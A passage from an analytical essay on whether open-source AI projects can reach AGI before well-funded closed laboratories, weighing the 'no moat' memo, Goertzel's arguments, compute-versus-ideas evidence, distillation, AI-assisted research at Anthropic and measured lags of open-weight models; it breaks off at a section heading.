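For a few weeks in 2023, language models seemed to be developing the way Linux had. In February, Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA, and within a week someone leaked the weights. Hobbyists and university groups immediately began improving the models. In early April, an engineer at Google circulated a memo warning his colleagues that open source was "lapping us". Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified its writer as Luke Sernau. A moat, in Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

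Sernau wrote that outsiders were using $100 and 13 billion weights to do things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Much of this was due to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning of a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts all of its 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

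W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, training has to set only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than for a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. People could make a correction for about $100, share it without sharing the model, and add it to corrections that others had made. Sernau expected these small improvements to accumulate until they outweighed the advantage of starting with a larger model, and he thought giant models were slowing Google down.

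Sernau's evidence for the quality of the small models came mostly from ordinary conversation. Students and researchers at several universities built Vicuna for $300, and it appeared to match Google's chatbot Bard when another AI model judged them, a method Sernau called suspect. Human judges preferred Berkeley's Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Conversations like these may not reveal which model is better at difficult work. Vicuna's makers had also trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so some of its ability came from a closed model.

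The memo also supports open collaboration less than its slogan suggests. Most of the work that impressed Sernau started from a model that Meta had paid to train. He thought Meta was the one clear winner because it could put the public's improvements straight into its own products. His point supports the race argument's premise about copying.

Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed, although he told The Verge that he hadn't read it in detail (*That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*). Sernau was partly right about prices. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI was under growing pressure to charge less, because cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were good enough for many users. But he was wrong about giant models. OpenAI and Anthropic led with very large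 ones, and the open-weight models that came closest were mostly large models that companies had trained themselves. Hobbyists did not produce a rival by accumulating corrections to small models.

### Whether a breakthrough would bring money

Goertzel expected a breakthrough to bring an open project the money it needed. He agreed with Giulio that big companies would try to copy the research, but thought several well-funded groups would then compete, including the one that had made the breakthrough. He said he had already discussed AGI in depth with one national leader. He conceded that Giulio's scenario was possible if the inventors could not raise substantial funds, though he thought this unlikely.

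The commenter who replied that people recognise breakthroughs only after an expensive demonstration cited Bayesian program learning, which can learn a new concept from a single instance. The commenter believed it could completely replace deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and that experts were ignoring it. Ten years later the leading systems are still neural networks. The example still supports the commenter's point, though not as intended, because a government official in 2016 would have heard many confident claims like this, most of them wrong, and would have had no way to pick out the right one without an expensive demonstration.

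Goertzel has since come close to agreeing. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), podcast host Liron Shapira reminded him that he had once predicted AGI within ten years. Goertzel replied that his talks from around 2007 had promised it in ten years "if we really, really try", and that nobody with resources had tried until ChatGPT appeared. He said people put serious money into a technology only after someone has proved it in a very practical way. The company that provided that proof for language models had already raised a billion dollars.

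Goertzel also gave an example of an open project that lacked funding. His friend Josef Urban wants to translate all known mathematics into a form that computers can check, and to publish the result. According to Goertzel, Urban can't afford the server time, while companies with venture capital do similar work and keep it secret.

Goertzel's own projects have found an unusual source of funds. SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017, issued digital tokens and kept a reserve to pay developers. When Shapira interviewed Goertzel, the tokens of the alliance SingularityNET had joined had a total market value of $541 million, though that is not the same as having that much to spend. *'In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized'* reported in 2025 that SingularityNET had invested $53 million in a supercomputer. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 was about 2,300 times that amount.

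Even if investors recognise an open breakthrough, its inventors may have little time to use the investment. In January 2017, Hibbard noted in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, thought better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only about a year. An open project would have to raise the money, buy the machines and hire the staff within that year, while a company like Google would already have all three.

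### One trick or many parts

Goertzel credited Hibbard with the point that the dispute over openness depends on how people expect AGI to be designed. Goertzel expected a system of many components rather than a single trick, and he thought a large and varied community would have much more to offer such a project.

Some of those components would matter little to any company's business, but academics or hobbyists might still give them "loving care". A company could in theory hire an equally varied community, but Goertzel thought none had enough money to put first-rate teams on the peripheral parts as well. He also expected commercial goals to narrow a company's thinking, so that its staff would overlook promising directions. If a small elite group was better at some part of the work, it could copy the open code and develop its own version. One of his readers compared AGI to physics, in which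 a few laboratories can build a nuclear weapon but the science behind it came from researchers all over the world.

Goertzel and Pitt added an argument from software known as Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A closed project rarely gets as much criticism as a public one, and outside theorists cannot find flaws in a design they have never seen. Public scrutiny works well for ordinary code, which people can read, but less well for a neural network's weights, because people cannot spot a mistake by reading through billions of numbers. Outsiders who download the weights can still test the model's behaviour, and they can criticise any code and data the developer has published.

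Goertzel also expected a design with many parts to leak over the years of work, and he doubted that a government laboratory would keep the secret much better than a company, given the number of spies and double agents. By 2026 he had an example, because Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 600,000 lines of the software behind Claude Code, its programming tool. He told Shapira that the code was full of complicated techniques added around the language model, and he concluded that scale alone had not produced the tool's abilities.

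The leak supports Goertzel's expectations about many parts and about secrecy. But it exposed the software around the model, not the weights, which are the expensive part. It also shows that a closed company can build a system with many parts. And secrets don't necessarily leak to open projects, because staff who leave one rich company often take what they know to another. In his 2023 memo, Sernau complained that Google was sharing everything with OpenAI because OpenAI kept hiring its senior researchers.

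Hibbard accepted much of this picture and still expected the rich to win. He thought intelligence needs knowledge as well as computing power, and that a machine can gain knowledge only so fast because it has to interact with the world. He therefore doubted that any system would suddenly leap ahead. Gradual progress makes secrecy less useful, but he thought few institutions could afford enough computing power.

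In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people look for errors and encourage political cooperation. These, too, would be reasons to build AI in the open even if it took longer.

### Talent and mergers

Secret projects will lack the best researchers if those researchers insist on publishing. Goertzel thought open-source communities already had many people with great technical skill. Hibbard wanted the best AI developers to refuse to work on secret projects, and in 2016 he was encouraged that DeepMind was releasing its work as open source.

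DeepMind belonged to Google, though, so a rich company could attract researchers who liked to publish simply by letting them do so. Many were also willing to accept secrecy. By 2023 Google's researchers were leaving for OpenAI even though, as Sernau noted, OpenAI had a closed policy. Better pay, more computing power and the chance to work on the leading model can evidently make up for publishing less. In 2026 Goertzel cited senior departures from the big laboratories, including those of OpenAI's chief research officer and the head of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, as evidence that experts were losing faith in scaling. But by his own account, some who left had started new ventures and others were working in secret, so their departures don't show a preference for open work.

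Some advocates also expect open projects to join forces more readily than companies do, because they have no shareholders to protect. SingularityNET, for example, merged its token with those of two other projects in 2024. But open licences also make it easy for developers to split off. When Goertzel saw OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks, he liked the idea but thought the code was a "horrible mess", so his team wrote its own version, OmegaClaw, in its own programming language. This was quick and probably sensible, and no company could have stopped it, but it left two projects where there had been one. Projects can share ideas freely without pooling their effort, and a large training run needs people to pool their machines and money.

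### "Sooner not later"

Goertzel and Pitt's ninth recommendation in 2012 was to "develop advanced AGI sooner not later". Computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same AGI design would take longer to build in 2012 than in 2022. They saw the slowness as an advantage because it would give people time to work out the ethics during development. They argued that if serious work started late, cheap and powerful hardware would let people who cared little about ethics build AGI quickly by brute force.

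This is mainly an argument about safety, but it also implies that a careful open project could get far enough ahead to matter. However, an open project publishes its work, so careless developers can start from its latest results. And if a design needs a great deal of computing power to work at all, starting early may produce little until the hardware arrives, and by then everyone can use it.

The plan has not fared well since then. Goertzel and his colleagues were already working on OpenCog when he and Pitt wrote, yet in 2026 he told Shapira that they had spent the previous three years building infrastructure to run their methods at scale, and that it now basically worked. Meanwhile, companies had gone ahead with large neural networks. Goertzel can reply that an early start never got a fair trial because almost nobody funded one. That may be true, but he would then be conceding that a good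 idea and a long head start were not enough without resources.

### Who still expects an open project to be first

Goertzel thinks an open project can reach artificial general intelligence first. Shapira asked him to imagine a dial that would halve the time every research group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." He wants to build a community of developers like that of Linux rather than raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. The community would have its own server farms and software that could also draw on people's phones and laptops. He thinks this is the only way to beat the big companies, but he admitted that his projects needed much more computing power and many more people.

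When Goertzel announced OpenBGI, he thought that human-level AGI could come within 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take 36 to 48. He was confident because he believed the well-funded companies' approach was nearing its limits. He wrote that ten times the training compute now brought only about twice the improvement on benchmarks, and that the gains were not in the kinds of generalisation that mattered. He also argued that companies chasing quick rewards would struggle to build a system whose benefits appeared only once all its parts worked together. An open project could have an advantage there if its contributors stay patient and it has funding for computers.

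GPT-6 Astra's results soon cast doubt on the claim about generalisation. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reviewed them in September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI into unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goals and rules for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The difference between the two scores supports Goertzel's view that memory matters, but a closed company's model achieved both.

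OpenAI also had a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI says this model generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It says it then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. An open project that caught up with the best public model could therefore still be behind OpenAI's unreleased one.

Other advocates make a more cautious claim. Fair Observer's article describes decentralised networks as closing the gap and suggests that they may eventually beat both the United States and China. It compares them to the personal computer, which looked marginal beside IBM's mainframes until it took over. Like Linux, the personal computer came after the machines it displaced, so this is a prediction about who wins in the end, and it could come true even if a closed company reached AGI first.

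A slowdown limited to the leaders would help anyone trying to catch up. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, agreed that the risks were real but thought the proposal mixed sincere worry with self-interest and elitism.

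OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the race to AGI may already be over. After Astra's release he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society objected that neither had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. A closed company reached AGI first by Brockman's standard, but nobody has yet met Goertzel's, which includes continual learning and real creativity.

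## Whether computing power or ideas decide the order

The race argument assumes that building AGI takes large resources, and for language models the largest expense is compute. If good ideas can substitute for compute, an open project with clever contributors and little money has a chance. By 2017, Ilya Sutskever believed that compute mattered more. Researchers have since measured hundreds of models and can roughly estimate how much compute and ideas each contribute to progress.

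### What compute buys

The most obvious thing a well-funded actor can buy is a larger training run. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They found that among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

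They then compared the best model from the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which they estimate would have added 2.9 by itself, more than the whole rise. Methods that had spread across the field added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

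That share is probably too high. When they looked only at the major developers' larger models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, GPT-4.5's extra compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5. They also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and are the clearest recent case of an idea making models much better. They had to use outside estimates of the compute behind closed models, although dropping those models did not change the general pattern.

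Ideas made more difference below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold over the period. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. So a poor developer with good methods can cheaply match what the leaders achieved some time ago, but that does not put it ahead of them.

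AI companies also need compute for experiments. They use most of their compute for these rather than for final training runs, as Anson Ho points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes before using it in an expensive run. More recently, developers have also used compute to run many copies of a model as research assistants.

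Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. If a rival matched Anthropic's spending today but never increased it, and Anthropic's growth continued at the same rate, the rival would be spending a tenth as much as Anthropic within about 20 months.

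### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Ho asked whether a developer can keep up when its rivals have ten times its compute. This is a realistic gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, spent together. What counts in such a contest is effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency × compute

A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute has to use it ten times as efficiently to match that rival. A new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the gap at tenfold, so a poorer developer catches up only through things that help it more than they help its rivals. Ho considered three ways it might do this, which were inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models.

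Developers who are short of compute have good reason to look for ways to save it, and a failed experiment wastes less when the training run is small. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, developed a way to cut the memory a model needs while it runs (MLA) and a method of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, that uses less compute (GRPO).

Ho nevertheless expects richer developers to invent faster. They can run more experiments, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones. They can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (which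 predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

This record does not settle whether the ideas depended on compute. Ho concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute to have them. Google and OpenAI also employed many of the field's best researchers, so their compute may have led to the ideas, or they may have used their money to hire people who would have had the same ideas anywhere. An open project with no money is at a disadvantage either way, but if the second explanation is right, it could do well if it attracted such people by other means.

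When DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew its general design but not its exact architecture or training method. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which it published on the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

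Reasoning models spread faster still. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months, some of which took several times less compute. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built one in about two weeks. He compares this to the four-minute mile, because people put much more effort into doing something once they know it is possible. The true delay was longer than these figures, because OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

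Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that immediately understood a rival's method might need three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could just copy the results. Economists have found that spillovers between firms are real but moderate. In one estimate, when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. Market value doesn't measure AI capability, but the estimate gives little reason to expect a tenfold effect.

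Well-funded developers also benefit from copying. They read the academic literature, study open models and hire researchers from universities, while increasingly keeping their own methods secret. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, use internal data to study whether the company's progress was speeding up. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out that November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and also said that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic evidently believes that its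 ideas would be valuable to competitors, which would make little sense if only compute mattered.

A poorer developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho thinks distillation helps poorer developers more than copying or inventing does, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, perhaps 100 billion tokens.

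DeepSeek has shown what much less text can do. It took about 4 billion tokens from its reasoning model R1 and used them to train several smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME and MATH, which contain competition mathematics, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
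|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How well distillation appears to work depends heavily on the test. The smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The MATH results alone would suggest that distillation could easily close a tenfold gap.

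Ho therefore looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI probably distilled its mini models from larger ones, and they also perform fairly well. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. From this patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

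Distillation has other limits. The developer still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. A leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. And although distillation helps a follower catch up, the follower would have to add something the leader does not have to get ahead.

Ho concluded that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole disadvantage at the frontier. He did not rule it out, particularly if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and he said his evidence was quite limited. One reason for caution is that the gains from distillation, inventing and copying multiply. A developer that gained fourfold on its rivals by distillation, and one and a half times by each of the other two, would be nine times as efficient as they are, which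 is nearly enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. But Ho sees no reason to think that inventing and copying favour developers with less compute, and if they do not, only the fourfold gain remains.

### Cheap successes and expensive disappointments

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known evidence that ideas can make up for a lack of computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and about 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little extra compute to teach it to reason. If that figure is right, DeepSeek got close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. But o1 was already public when R1 appeared in January 2025, so R1 is evidence that a poorer developer can follow a leader using less compute, but not that it could have got there first.

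More comparisons are possible with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. These scores and compute estimates come from Epoch AI:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
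| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, so better methods and data have replaced a lot of compute over time. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute, but nearly six months later. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the margins of error on the four later scores overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

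The Grok models are evidence that compute doesn't decide everything. Elon Musk's company xAI used more than seven times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, and got a slightly lower score. Its previous model, Grok 3, was also closed and took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, which had come out four weeks earlier. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Grok 3 a score of 138.7 and R1 a score of 139.3. This is probably largely because R1 was a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 was not. A single idea could therefore be worth an enormous amount of compute, but this one came from OpenAI, which was already ahead of both companies.

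A developer's training compute can also differ from its total resources. xAI was probably only fifth among the leading developers in total compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and had put an unusually large share of it into single training runs. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising Epoch AI's research, reported that Anthropic had later agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A company that could use that compute to build the world's best model would have little reason to rent it to a competitor.

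Meta had a similar disappointment in April 2025, when it released the first Llama 4 models to a poor reception. It reportedly discussed abandoning the largest, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. It then hired heavily for a new laboratory. A year later, its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the index, less than three points behind the best model that Epoch AI had scored by then. Meta's money did not prevent the first failure, but it paid for a second attempt, which Arcee AI might not have been able to afford if its one big gamble had failed.

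### Whether money is necessary or sufficient

Money is not enough, since xAI and Meta both had plenty and fell short, but the evidence so far strongly suggests that it is necessary. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. The companies behind those models were all well funded. None of the cheap models in the table was the world's best when it was released.

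How much money a developer needs depends on how much its rivals have. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet in April 2026 its Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 overtook it by two points a week later. A moderate disadvantage in compute therefore doesn't decide who leads, as ChatGPT's head start over Google had already suggested. But no developer has yet taken the lead with a tenth of the leader's compute. So an open project probably needs compute within a small factor of the leaders', and must use it better than they do.

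Funding also doesn't always determine how much compute a developer can get. American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying all the chips they could pay for, while a donor gave Marin, an open project, compute it could never have bought. Marin's planned training run would use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of what R1 took, so an open collaboration can now get enough compute for a run of that size. GPT-5, already more than a year old, took about 24 times as much as Marin's planned run.

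Nothing in Ho's analysis would keep an open-weight model from leading if a company with as much compute as OpenAI chose to publish one.

### When AI does the research

Compute and ideas are becoming harder to separate because developers can use compute to produce ideas. A rich developer can run more copies of a better model on its research problems than a poor one. Ho called this a wildcard that could widen the difference in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, he thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

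Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a way to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it did none entirely on its own. About 30,000 agents, or copies of a model working through tasks, were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

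Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic designed these measures and applied them to its own product, so METR's study is more useful for judging whether this activity speeds up the work.

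METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they used the company's version of the ECI to estimate that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but stressed how uncertain that was.

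The size of the effect is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) had explained that people overestimate such gains partly because they use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, similarly argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic produced need not mean eightfold faster progress, because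 if half of a project is coding and half is something that AI doesn't speed up, even instant coding only doubles the pace.

Still, even a doubling of the pace of research would matter if only the leader had it. A follower might be six months behind when the leader starts to make two years' worth of progress each year while the follower makes one. A year later, the follower would need 18 months to reach the leader's position at that point, even though the ratio of their compute had not changed. If the follower's research also sped up by 50%, it would need only eight months.

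The second case may be closer to the truth, because anyone can rent the leaders' public models and use them for research. The leader's private advantages are its unreleased models and the number of copies it can afford to run, and both are considerable. Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7 because it included new unreleased models.

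In a report summarised by The Decoder, Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI does all of the research by itself and only compute limits the pace. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then have a tenth of the AI researchers. Its progress might be less than ten times slower, since thousands of agents working on the same problems will often duplicate one another's work. But a few people with a brilliant idea would be much less likely to beat a rich company, because the company could search for the same idea with far more AI researchers.

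### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence that ideas decide the order would be a model that led the world after training on a tenth of its rivals' compute. It would have to lead on the day it was released, across a broad range of tests, including new ones that its developer could not have prepared for. The developer would also need to have spent little on experiments and not to have distilled the model from the leader's. R1 and Kimi K2.5 don't qualify because neither led when it was released. One such model would show that a poorly funded project can be first, and if it happened more than once, the premise about resources would be hard to defend.

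If the leaders' spending keeps growing faster than everyone else's, and the others fall further behind as the spending gap widens, compute is probably deciding the order. If the others keep pace anyway, ideas are spreading fast enough to make up for the gap in spending. METR's study already counts against the simplest version of the compute view, because Anthropic's progress sped up without any faster growth in training compute. However, the ideas behind that acceleration belong to a very rich company that is keeping them secret.

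Closed developers also seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model. If a rival trained a leading model on a tenth of the usual compute, outsiders might have to rely on a speculative estimate to notice.

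## How far open models trail closed ones

If the race argument is right, closed developers should reach each level of ability before open ones. Researchers can check this for language models by comparing when closed and open models first reached the same score. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind. Much of that range comes from differences in tests and methods.

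### Looking back and looking ahead

To measure a lag, researchers take an open model's score and find the first closed model that scored at least as well:

lag = (day the open model's weights came out) − (day the closed model came out)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models trail closed ones, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. When DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, a closed model had first reached R1's score 130 days earlier.

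After an open model matches a closed one, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had changed.

This kind of lag measures the time since closed models were at the level open models have reached now. The time open models will need to reach the current level of closed models is a different quantity, and it can only be forecast. The two are equal if open and closed models improve at the same steady pace. If closed models have just made a big jump, catching up will probably take longer than the measured lag.

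In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed closed models. Closed models had reached its provisional score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and scaling01 put its score at about 161. On Moonshot's trend, the company would match that score in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic's announcement. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, matching it would take 11 months.

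Moonshot may have been a little faster than that. scaling01 considered Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, about as capable as Mythos Preview. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, seven months after the Mythos announcement. The two indexes use different tests, so this is only a rough check on the forecast.

### Three months, four months or seven

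In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open models had taken to reach the same ECI scores as closed ones. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch AI rounded to "around 3 months". The average difference in score was 7 points. The lag varied widely. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024.

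Epoch AI estimated the lag again in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the method had changed and the earlier estimate's interval easily includes four.

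The two results from May 2026 seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years) to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time from a different random sample of the benchmark results. An open model has caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can count as caught up even when it is probably worse. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but Kimi would count as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

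If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. The rest of the difference is probably because closed models improve in jumps. When an open model's score falls between those of two successive closed models, Epoch AI measures the lag from the release of the better one. The conversion assumes that closed models improve steadily, in which case they would have passed that score somewhat earlier.

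The four-month figure measures how long closed models have been clearly better. The figure of six or seven months is more useful for judging who reaches a given level first, because an open model must actually reach that level to count.

A lag in months also does not show how much less the follower can do. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs, and counts a task length as within a model's ability if the model succeeds half the time. A model four months behind would then manage tasks shorter by a factor of

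2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2

If the leader could do tasks that take a person 24 hours, the follower could do tasks that take about 11. With a seven-month lag, the leader's tasks would be 3.8 times as long as the follower's, and the follower would manage a little over six hours. This assumes that open models improve along the same path as closed ones on this kind of work. When progress speeds up, a constant lag in months leaves the follower further behind in ability.

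### One model with six different lags

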